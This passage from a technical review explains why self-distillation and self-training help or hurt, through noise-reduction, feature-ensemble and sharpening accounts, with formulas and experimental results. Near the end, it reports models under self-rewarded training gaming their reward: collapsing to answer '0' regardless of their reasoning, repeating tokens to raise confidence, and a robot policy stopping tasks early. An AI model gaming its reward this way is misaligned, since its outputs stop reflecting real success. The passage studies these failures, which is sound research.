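In the second round of the air-quality result, ξ was −16.2, so the student's targets were 17.2 times the true labels minus 16.2 times its teacher's predictions, which is very little like imitation. With values like these, repeated self-distillation becomes a flexible way to choose a separate penalty for each direction. Held-out labels guide the choice, as they do for ridge, but there are more settings to choose between. Because a longer chain with freely chosen mixtures can always reproduce a shorter one, extra tuned rounds never hurt in theory, whereas the untuned rounds of Mobahi and colleagues eventually do.

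### Denoising and signal forgetting

The students described so far train on the same inputs as their teachers. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies students that get fresh inputs, which is closer to training a language model on its own answers to new prompts. Each model is linear and has more weights (p) than training examples per round (n). The first model trains on noisy labels, and each later one trains on its predecessor's predictions for new inputs, with no further noise added.

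When p is larger than n, many settings of the weights fit n examples perfectly, and training finds the smallest. The student therefore keeps only the part of its teacher's weights that affects the outputs on its own n inputs, and the rest becomes zero. The teacher's errors are spread over all directions, so with each new set of inputs, some of them don't affect the outputs and the student loses them. A signal along a direction in which inputs vary a lot lasts longer, because it affects the outputs on almost any set of inputs.

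In the simplest case, inputs have variance s along the direction of the signal and variance 1 along all others. Let r² be the squared size of the true weights, σ² the variance of the label noise, and τ = p/n − 1. After t rounds the risk, meaning the expected squared error on new examples, is

R(t) = r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]² + V(t).

The first term is the error caused by signal forgetting. The second, V(t), is the random error. It starts slightly above σ²/τ and shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ per round, apart from a small addition from the random choice of inputs.

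For a model with twice as many weights as examples, s = 25, r = 1 and σ² = 4, the formula gives these values:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.07 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 3.11 |

The risk curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at three rounds. As the rounds continue, the risk approaches 25, the risk of always predicting zero. The U appears because random error fades faster than the signal. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, both fade at the same rate and there is no U. If each student has at least as many examples as weights, it recovers its teacher exactly, so distillation changes nothing. The CIFAR-100 students of Stanton and colleagues likewise lost their advantage as they came to match their teachers.

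Wu and colleagues extend a classical technique, generalised cross-validation, to find the round with the lowest risk without a separate set of labelled examples. A model's errors on its own training labels make it look better than it is, so their method corrects them. For each original label, it takes the round-t model's error and adds the first model's error multiplied by a factor that depends only on the inputs. They prove that the average square of these corrected errors approaches the true risk plus σ² as the data grow. Since σ² is the same for every round, the best round to stop at is the one with the lowest estimate.

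The proofs assume a linear model, Gaussian inputs and an independent set of inputs in each round. In simulations with a strong enough signal, repeated self-training beat ridge regression with the best λ, though the researchers have not proved this. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 behaved much as predicted. At a noise level of 0.4, its test error fell and then rose, while at 0.8 it kept falling for longer.

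### Pretraining on scarce text

The next word in ordinary text is partly a matter of chance, though it isn't wrong in the way a mislabelled photograph's label is. After "She ordered a", both "coffee" and "soup" are reasonable, but any one document has only one of them. A language model that trains on the same documents many times begins to memorise which word each one happened to use. The noise view implies that a teacher's soft labels, which spread probability over the reasonable words, should protect a student from this memorisation.

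*Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested the idea at eight levels of data scarcity and with two sizes of model. It measured scarcity against the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter. When there was less data than that, self-distillation beat direct training. It also beat weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters during training, and averaging the parameters over recent training steps. The researchers recommend large models, which learn more from the same text even though they overfit more easily, and advise against changing the temperature of the teacher's predictions.

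*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect of a related procedure in which the teacher supplies generated text instead of soft labels. The teacher had 300 million parameters, and the real training text was 209 million tokens long. One student of the same size trained on 16 passes through the real text, mixed with an equal amount of the teacher's text. Another trained only on the teacher's text. Both saw about 6.7 billion tokens in total. The teacher's loss on held-out text was 3.71. The student trained on the mixture did better, at 3.44, while the one trained without real text did much worse, at 4.07.

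Refitting to the teacher's output alone was therefore not enough. In the terms of the ridge example, the student without real text lost more signal than noise. The teacher's text helped the other student because it restrained the student's changes while it learned more from the real text. The teacher's text was therefore a regulariser in a looser sense than the theorems use.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) separates the effect of random variation from that of memorisation. None of its training runs repeated any text, so students had little opportunity to memorise accidents in the data. They still improved when trained on a suitable mixture of real next tokens and a teacher's soft labels, and even small, undertrained teachers helped larger students. These results support the trade between bias and variance at the centre of the noise view, in which a soft label can be somewhat biased and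 still be a steadier target than a single random word. However, training a student larger than its teacher is not strictly self-distillation.

### Gains without noisy labels

On the noise view, self-distillation should bring little or no gain when the labels are clean, and researchers found this to be true for linear models. But born-again networks beat their teachers on CIFAR-100 with the dataset's ordinary labels. A defender of the view can reply that some CIFAR-100 photographs are ambiguous, which might also explain why adding the true labels back did harm. However, the theorems describe models with fixed features, while a born-again network can learn new features. The account based on combined features would also explain the gain without any noise.

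Language models that train on their own answers are even harder to fit into the theory. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen improved at programming through training that involved no human labels that might have been wrong and no small dataset that the model had overfitted. The theory of Wu and colleagues also doesn't explain how this training could have filtered out noise left in Qwen's parameters by its original training, even if the programming problems are treated as the theory's fresh inputs. The student in the theory starts from zero and keeps only what can be learned about the teacher from the new inputs, whereas Qwen's student started as a copy of its teacher. In the linear model, such a student already matches its targets, so it keeps all of the teacher's noise along with the signal.

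Weight decay could still shrink the student's parameters during fine-tuning, but only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand training steps would shrink them by about 0.1%. Meanwhile, training on one sampled solution per problem adds randomness.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues continued to pretrain OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on the models' own text over several rounds. This naive self-training improved neither the models' prediction of text nor their performance on other tasks. If retraining a language model on its own text automatically removed noise, the early rounds should have helped. Qwen's gain more likely came from the altered sampling, because temperature and truncation change the training target.

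## The view that it combines features, as an ensemble does

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks and usually makes fewer errors than any one of them. On the ensemble view, a self-distilled student gets part of this benefit in a single network, because it learns some useful features on its own and others from its teacher. This view fits several experiments on image classifiers, but it cannot explain gains in a student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher.

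### The puzzle of ensembles

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-34 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. All ten classified almost every training image correctly, and each scored close to their average of 71.7% on the test set. Averaging their outputs raised test accuracy to 76.9%.

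The extra parameters don't explain this gain, because training the sum of ten networks as one large network gave only 68.9%. A single ResNet-34 trained to match the ensemble's outputs reached 73.7%. One network can therefore learn more useful features than it picks up from the labels alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models with fixed random features, where training only decides how much weight each feature gets. Self-distillation beat ordinary training in only 3 of 13 comparisons, though the baseline was the best of ten runs, which is harder to beat than the average they used for neural networks. They concluded that a theory of self-distillation has to describe how networks learn features, which the linear models behind the noise view leave out.

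### An example with two features per class

Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats. It can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and a cat by its ears or its eyes. Both features are visible in 80% of the pictures of each class, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Each picture also contains a faint trace of one feature of the other class. For instance, a car's headlights may look slightly like a cat's eyes.

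Training on hard labels then goes as follows:

1. The network's random starting parameters happen to respond a little more to one feature of each class, say wheels for cars and ears for cats. Training strengthens these responses first.
2. The network soon classifies 90% of the training pictures correctly and with confidence. Since the gradient depends on the gap between prediction and target, these pictures almost stop affecting the parameters.
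3. The remaining 10% show only headlights or only eyes. They are too few to teach the network a new feature, so it memorises them from accidental details. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new pictures.

Suppose the teacher recognises cats by their eyes, while the student recognises them by their ears. Given a car with slightly cat-like headlights, the teacher gives "cat" a small probability and the student gives it almost none. The student already fits the hard label "car", so only the teacher's soft label gives it an error to correct. To match the soft label, the student has to respond to eyes. It therefore learns a feature of cats from a picture of a car, much as Hinton and colleagues' student model learned about 3s from other digits.

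The teacher and student start with different random parameters, so for each class they learn different features half of the time. When they do, the student also learns the teacher's feature and makes no errors on that class. Otherwise, it still misclassifies 10% of the pictures in that class. Its average error is therefore 5%, half of the teacher's.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this result for a two-layer network and a large number of classes. If a share μ of the pictures (20% in the example) clearly show only one of their class's two features, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ. Self-distillation lowers the error to at most 0.26μ, and a large enough ensemble lowers it to at most 0.001μ.

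In the proof, the student first trains on the true labels until it has learned its own features, then trains on the teacher's outputs. It also has to start from different random parameters than its teacher, because if the two networks were identical, their outputs would already match and the student would learn nothing.

### How well the theorem fits real networks

The theorem implies that self-distillation should capture about half of the gain from an ensemble. The accuracies that Allen-Zhu and Li measured on CIFAR-100 allow a rough check:

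| Network | Single | Self-distilled | Ensemble of ten | Share of ensemble gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 29% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 78.1% | 81.1% | 37% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 81.5% | 46% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 64% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.2% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 66% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.0% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 70% |

Some of the shares are above one half and others are below it. Real classes have more than two features, so an exact match would be surprising. Other explanations could also produce gains of this size.

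In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether images contain several features that are each enough to identify the class. They took the many channels of a trained network's intermediate outputs and trained new networks on only an eighth of them. For one ResNet-28-4, the accuracy of a single network fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, while that of an ensemble fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. This supports the premise that different parts of the data are enough to identify a class, but it doesn't show that a self-distilled student acquires its teacher's features.

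### Repeated rounds

If every new student added an independent set of features, the error in the example would fall from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% over three rounds. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 in twelve settings, with three runs of each. The settings combined two types of network, training with and without data augmentation, and three weights on the true labels.

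The first round improved accuracy in eleven of the twelve settings, but the second lowered it in nine. Only two settings improved in every round. In a typical case, a ResNet-18's accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. The differences are small, and the researchers chose the model for each round by its test accuracy, so any single rise or fall means little. Still, there was no general pattern of error falling steadily with each round.

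This counts against the simplest form of the ensemble view. A defender can answer that later students are not independent, because their teachers' soft labels influence which features they learn. Results in the same paper support this reply. The outputs of student and teacher became more similar with each round, and an ensemble of successive generations did worse than one of independently trained networks, as would be expected if the generations shared features.

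The researchers instead preferred the explanation that self-distillation leads to flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss, and flat minima often go with better accuracy on new data. On CIFAR-10, the first student was in a flatter minimum than its teacher, and further rounds brought no consistent change. But flatness doesn't account for every gain either. In the paper's own test on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) even though it was in a slightly sharper minimum.

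### Teachers that have learned nothing

The ensemble view assumes that a teacher's soft labels contain knowledge the student lacks. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) removed that knowledge completely by using untrained networks with random parameters as teachers. The students had the same architecture and learned to match the teachers' outputs on ordinary images, without labels or data augmentation.

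To measure the quality of the features, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation, this time with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 35.5% accuracy with a random ResNet-18 teacher and 46.0% with its student. With another architecture, VGG11, the figures were 36.6% and 52.0%. Both students also beat a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, which reached 39.0%, so losing less of the image than their teachers cannot fully explain their improvement.

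The improvement depended on the images. Students trained on random noise instead of pictures showed no gain, while students trained on one set of photographs had better features for other sets too. The random teacher contained no information about photographs, so this information must have come from the images themselves.

These results show that a student can develop useful features without inheriting them. Sarnthein and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training process. The effect was strongest when the student started almost exactly at the teacher's parameters, though it also appeared with an independent start. The ensemble view suggests the opposite, because networks that start from nearly the same parameters should learn nearly the same features.

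However, features that support 46% or 52% accuracy are far worse than those of a fully trained network, which exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that some feature learning doesn't require knowledge in the soft labels, though such knowledge may still help. It doesn't show whether the same process improves a student when the teacher is already good.

### How students depart from their teachers

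Stanton and colleagues had found that students often fail to match their teachers closely, and that closer matching can remove the gain. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) examined these mismatches by comparing the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the teacher's most probable answer for each image or text.

Where the teacher was unsure, the student tended to be even less sure. This held on the test data in all 18 image settings and on the training data in 13 of them. In several language settings, the student was instead more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident.

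Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias in gradient descent, which learns the strong directions in the data faster than the weak ones. They prove for linear regression that distillation increases this bias, much as repeated ridge regression does. Suppose one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another. When direct training has learned 90% of the strong component, it has learned 21% of the weak one. If teacher and student each learn 95% of the strong component in their targets, the student also ends up with 90% of the strong component, but only 7% of the weak one.

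Wrong labels tend to lie along weak directions. When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, the teacher assigned those labels low probability and the student assigned them even less. Distillation raised test accuracy from 69.8% to 72.7%, compared with a rise from 72.5% to 74.6% with the original labels.

The same bias can do harm if the teacher has not yet learned something important along a weaker direction. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, distillation helped when the teacher had fitted the whole training set and hurt when it had fitted only half. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a ResNet-18 teacher fitted only 78% of the training images, and its student did no better on the test set.

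Allen-Zhu and Li's account does not predict that students will exaggerate their teachers' uncertainty, so these findings fit implicit regularisation better. Nagarajan and colleagues also object that distillation on CIFAR-100 helps even if it begins late in training, when one might expect the features to have formed already. This objection is weaker, because the student in the theorem also begins distillation only after training on the labels.

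### Replacing the teacher with a uniform target

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to separate the teacher's influence from that of regularisation. Some students learned from a mixture of the true labels and a real teacher's predictions. For others, a uniform target that gave every class the same probability replaced the teacher's predictions. This target contains no knowledge and only discourages overconfidence. A third group trained on the labels alone.

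The table shows the best accuracy for each method across the weights they tried, using one teacher per dataset.

| Dataset | Labels only | Real teacher | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet with augmentation | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |

Regularisation alone therefore produced gains at least as large as a teacher's. But accuracy depends on the weight given to the uniform target. On TinyImageNet, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.9 cut accuracy from 65.7% to 40.0%.

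This test of the ensemble view is less decisive than it seems, because every student started from the same random parameters as its teacher. In the theorem, those parameters determine which features a network learns, so Allen-Zhu and Li would expect little gain from combining the two networks' features. The experiment would be more informative if the students started from independent random parameters.

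Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their teachers. Where students had clearly learned something from the teacher, agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. For the augmented TinyImageNet teachers, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 12%. This difference may be partly because separately trained networks already agree on most correct answers, which leaves less room for an increase. Still, the result shows that a student can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its useful features, and that average accuracy can hide this.

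### Language models

The closest test in language models comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which also trained ensembles. The best directly trained model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57 on held-out text. An ensemble of eight models reached 3.32, and a single student trained on both real text and text generated by the ensemble reached 3.36. With one model as the teacher, the student reached 3.44, which is about half of the ensemble's improvement.

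That is close to what the two-feature theorem implies, and the researchers cite Allen-Zhu and Li to explain it. But they didn't measure which features the models had learned, so the gain may come from regularisation instead. They also found that changing only the order of the training data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, whereas in the theorem differences in features come from the starting parameters.

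The best members of a large ensemble trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model. The researchers suggest that overfitting may help the members learn different features. Averaging also cancels more random error when the members overfit, however, so this finding fits the noise view as well. A direct test would look for examples that the teacher gets right and a separately trained copy of the student gets wrong, and the reverse, and check whether the distilled student gets both kinds right. (*Multi-view* sometimes has another meaning in this field. In *AVSD* (2026), the views are different kinds of privileged context, such as a full solution or only its final answer, that the teacher sees and the student does not.)

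On the ensemble view, self-distillation should help less in fine-tuning, because teacher and student usually start from the same pretrained model and already share most of their features. Nagarajan and colleagues ran six self-distillation experiments with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on text classification. One student did better than its teacher, one did equally well and four did worse.

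The ensemble view cannot explain Qwen's gain at programming, because the student started as a copy of its teacher and had no features of its own to add.

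## The view that it sharpens what the model already prefers

Sharpening moves a model's probability towards the responses it already scores highest. Unlike the ensemble view, it can explain why a student improves when it starts as an exact copy of its teacher. The student needs no new features or facts, because it only has to produce reliably what the teacher sometimes produced. Huang and colleagues built a theory of how much sampling sharpening requires. Whether it improves the answers depends on whether the model's highest-scoring responses are its best ones. In experiments, a small amount of this training often helps, but models usually collapse after a lot of it.

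### Scoring a response and finding the best one

A language model can score a given response in one pass through the network by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. Finding the most likely response is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, is fast but can miss the most likely response. Huang and colleagues prove that finding that response is NP-hard even for a simple kind of language model, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

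A self-reward is a score for a response computed from the model alone. The theory uses log π(y | x), the log-probability of the whole response y given the prompt x under the base model π. Other self-rewards include the average log-probability per token, the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer, and the grade the model gives the response when asked. Self-training can search for responses with a high self-reward and store the result in the weights, so the model later produces such responses without searching.

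The search can find a likelier response than greedy decoding does. Suppose every response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1. Greedy decoding starts with A, so its response has probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The likeliest response starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

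The likeliest response has probability 0.36, so the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.01, and picking the likeliest of the ten finds it 99% of the time. Another method is to square the probability of every whole response and rescale the results to add up to one. This raises the likeliest response's probability to 0.52 and makes B the likelier first token, so greedy decoding now produces that response.

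| Response | Base model | Best of ten | Whole responses squared | Each token squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then any one of its three continuations | 0.20 each | 0.004 each | 0.16 each | 0.23 each |
| B, then the likely continuation | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| B, then the unlikely continuation | 0.04 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The last column shows the effect of sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which here makes the most likely response rarer. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that a low temperature rescales each next-token distribution separately, without accounting for what may follow each token. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses does account for this.

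### Two ways to train a sharpened model

Best-of-N fine-tuning has three steps:

1. Sample N responses to each prompt from the base model.
2. Keep the one with the highest self-reward.
3. Fine-tune the model on the responses kept.

Zhang and colleagues skipped this selection when they trained Qwen on its own programs, so their result needs another explanation.

The alternative is to use the self-reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The new model π̂ maximises

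E[log π(y | x)] − β KL(π̂‖π),

where the average is over responses sampled from π̂. Writing out the KL divergence turns this into

−β E[log π̂(y | x) − (1 + 1/β) log π(y | x)],

which is largest when π̂ is proportional to π raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this squares the base probabilities, as in the example. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the likeliest response.

Let y*(x) be the likeliest response to x under the base model. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts:

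P[π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε.

In practice, any δ below one half is enough. If a complete response has a probability above one half, then each of its tokens also has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding is certain to find the response.

The cost of sharpening depends on coverage, which the theory measures with the coefficient

C = E[1/π(y*(x) | x)].

For the prompt in the example, 1/0.36 is about 2.8. For a response of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.9, the figure is about 38,000. Since C is an average over prompts, a few prompts with very unlikely best responses can dominate it. (A looser version of the theory also accepts responses that are almost as likely as the best one, which lowers the requirement.)

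Let m be the total number of responses sampled and |Π| the number of different models that training could produce. For the hardest problems, any method that works only by sampling and scoring responses needs at least about

m ≥ C log|Π| / (ε² [1 + log(C/ε)])

samples to give y*(x) more than half the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Best-of-N fine-tuning succeeds with probability 1 − ρ when m is about

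C log(|Π|/ρ) log(1/δ) / (δε²).

For a fixed δ, the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the coverage coefficient roughly doubles the number of samples needed, and halving the share of failed prompts roughly quadruples it.

The lower bound assumes the same number of samples for every prompt. A method that stops early on easy prompts can replace ε² with ε. In the example, once the method has seen a response with probability 0.36, any more likely response would probably have appeared within a few more samples, so for δ = 0.1 it stops at nine samples. The reinforcement-learning version needs only two responses per prompt, but it needs more prompts and a clear gap in probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. If it also explores responses that the base model rarely produces, it can avoid depending on coverage for some simple kinds of model.

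### Which searches training can store

The candidates in best-of-N are independent, so fifty copies of a model could write them at the same time. Training the student on the results of this parallel search doesn't add work per response. The student still writes out its reasoning, but is more likely to choose a line of reasoning that the search would have selected.

A long chain of reasoning is serial, because each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer, the usual type of language model, has a fixed number of layers, and each token it writes gives it another pass through them. If training removed the written reasoning, the model would have to complete the whole chain in the few passes left before the answer. Some calculations have no known shortcut, such as squaring a number a million times and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are unknown.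 Huang and colleagues cite proofs that training cannot in general store serial computation, and claim only that best-of-N fine-tuning stores parallel computation.

Training may not enable a model to produce directly the response that a search would find, even if the search can run in parallel. In one construction, a model can't distinguish two opening tokens, so it gives them equal probability whatever its parameters are. Only one of them is followed by a high-probability continuation, so the most likely response starts with that token. Training can't raise the probability of this response above one half, though a search when answering would easily find it.

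Coverage also limits best-of-N, which can extract hidden knowledge only from responses that the base model already produces occasionally. A model guessing the factors of a 600-digit number would almost never sample the right pair, so best-of-N would have no correct answer to select, even though checking a pair is easy.

### Likelihood as a guide to correctness

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-50 selection by log-probability with seven models on six mathematics, logic and science tasks. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every model on every task. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved each model on at least one task and each task for at least one model, but some combinations of model and task got worse. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

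The failures had two main causes. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8k, the most likely responses were short and left out the reasoning. Selecting responses by average log-probability per token or by majority vote generally led to larger gains. With 50 samples, nearly every model produced at least one correct answer to most questions, so a better self-reward could in principle achieve much more.

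They also fine-tuned two of the models on the most likely of 50 responses. The table compares the accuracy of single samples from the trained model, averaged over three runs, with the base model's accuracy under greedy decoding. It gives the increase as a percentage of the base model's accuracy.

| Model | Task | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
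| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8k | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These results show that training can build at least part of the benefit of search into the model. Phi3.5-Mini still did worse after training than best-of-50 selection did when answering. Mistral-7B first got much worse and spent about 90% of its training recovering. The researchers report the best checkpoint from each run, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user could expect without the answers needed to identify that checkpoint.

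In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) improved a base model's answers without any training. They sampled from the model's power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a fixed power. Exact sampling is impractical, so they used a Markov chain that repeatedly proposes changes to a response and compares likelihoods to decide whether to keep them. Single answers were about as good as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that base models already contain much of the ability that reinforcement learning appears to add.

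Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the gains from power sampling come from the power distribution itself. They found that power samplers don't come close to that distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and that best-of-N with suitable scoring reproduces most of the samplers' gains. When they fine-tuned models to match the distribution much more closely, the gains were noisy and depended on the model and task. Selecting likely responses therefore seems to matter more than reaching the exact distribution that is the target in the reinforcement-learning version of the theory.

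### When the likeliest answer is wrong

A model's confidence can track correctness on one set of problems and not on another. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p, a majority vote over three samples is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p is 0.7, voting raises accuracy to 0.78, but when p is 0.4, it lowers accuracy to 0.35. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) therefore predicts that training on majority votes will help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer.

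In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed repeated rounds of this training on a single problem. Each round rewards the most common answer and penalises distance from the previous model. A round that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. If that answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 35%, the correct one falls to about 4%. Real training takes smaller steps, but the paper proves that it still ends with all the probability on the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and every step raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

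Defenders of self-rewarding can point to the experiments in which likelihood favoured correct answers, and to a theory of repeated rounds in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the current model scores its own responses by their log-probability, and the next model trains on those scores. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its most likely response at most half the probability after a single round is at least about √(κ log|Π|/n), where κ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model and n is the number of samples per round. A model with very spread-out probabilities can therefore fail to sharpen in one round.

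For T rounds, the theory gives an upper limit on the share of prompts where the final model gives its likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

[1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)] / (γδ√n).

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the series assigns to its most likely response to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response to a prompt and the second most likely. The κ term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds of training overcome a poor initial model.

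The formula gives little support for that conclusion. Because c also covers the starting model, κ is at most 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, 1/√c, so even infinitely many rounds can at most halve the limit. More importantly, Fu and colleagues define the "optimal" response as the one to which the current model assigns the highest probability. A model that answered "0" to every question with probability 1 would fully meet their standard. Their theory describes how a model becomes consistent with itself, so showing that its answers also get better requires evidence about the particular model and task.

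### Confidence and majority vote as the only reward

Several groups have tested self-rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model samples several answers to each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority vote as the reward. At first, this matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later the model's accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned five self-rewards separately, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. A longer run with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

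The way a model fails depends on how the score treats length. A response of 10 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35. A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.006, even though each token is more probable. Rewarding total probability therefore made answers too short. Rewards that average confidence over tokens have the opposite weakness, because a model can raise the average by adding predictable text. In the experiments of He and colleagues, two rewards of this kind led to repetition, while a third made the model worse only gradually. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model rewarded for low uncertainty repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit.

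Similar problems can affect robots. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) used a robot-control model's confidence in its own movements as a reward. The success rate fell from 17.3% to 11.0% on a set of long simulated tasks with only one demonstration to start from. The model was most confident about the early stages of a task, so attempts that stopped early earned higher rewards.

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces first choices, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident and its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is close to what the theory of sharpening implies for a single problem.

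Training on many problems at once can go wrong in a way that this theory does not cover. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority vote as the reward. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to a question about a turning wheel, after deriving the right formula. Every sampled answer was "0", so the reward was at its maximum. The collapsed majority-vote model in *Co-rewarding* also answered "0" after correct reasoning. Sharpening each problem separately would require "0" to have been the most common answer to every one of these questions before training, which is hard to believe.

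### How training on one problem changes others

He and colleagues also found that training on some problems can help with others. They trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring response was usually wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. This was a favourable test, because those were the two problems that had changed from wrong to right in the individual runs, and the model's highest-scoring responses to them were usually correct. In another run, the model trained on 32 problems where almost all of its initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two competition benchmarks.

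*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why wrong votes can do little harm. A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and changes parameters that all of them share. A problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong vote hardly affects its own problem. Wrong votes do harm only if their errors point in the same direction across many problems. Otherwise, the errors largely cancel in a big batch, while the part of the useful signal that the problems share adds up.

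They compared the gradients from majority votes with those from true answers in five models. After a correction for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. They then tested the explanation by corrupting the true labels. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the average direction didn't change. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking long correct answers wrong and short wrong answers correct, the cosine between the corrupted and correct directions fell to 0.29. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At 31% it was −0.13, so training would have made the model slightly worse.

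Majority-vote training also corrected mistakes on held-out problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 66 of 134 hard held-out mathematics problems. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 answers were right, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. Sharpening therefore involves more than making each problem's most common answer more likely. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because training extended tendencies the model already had on some problems to others.

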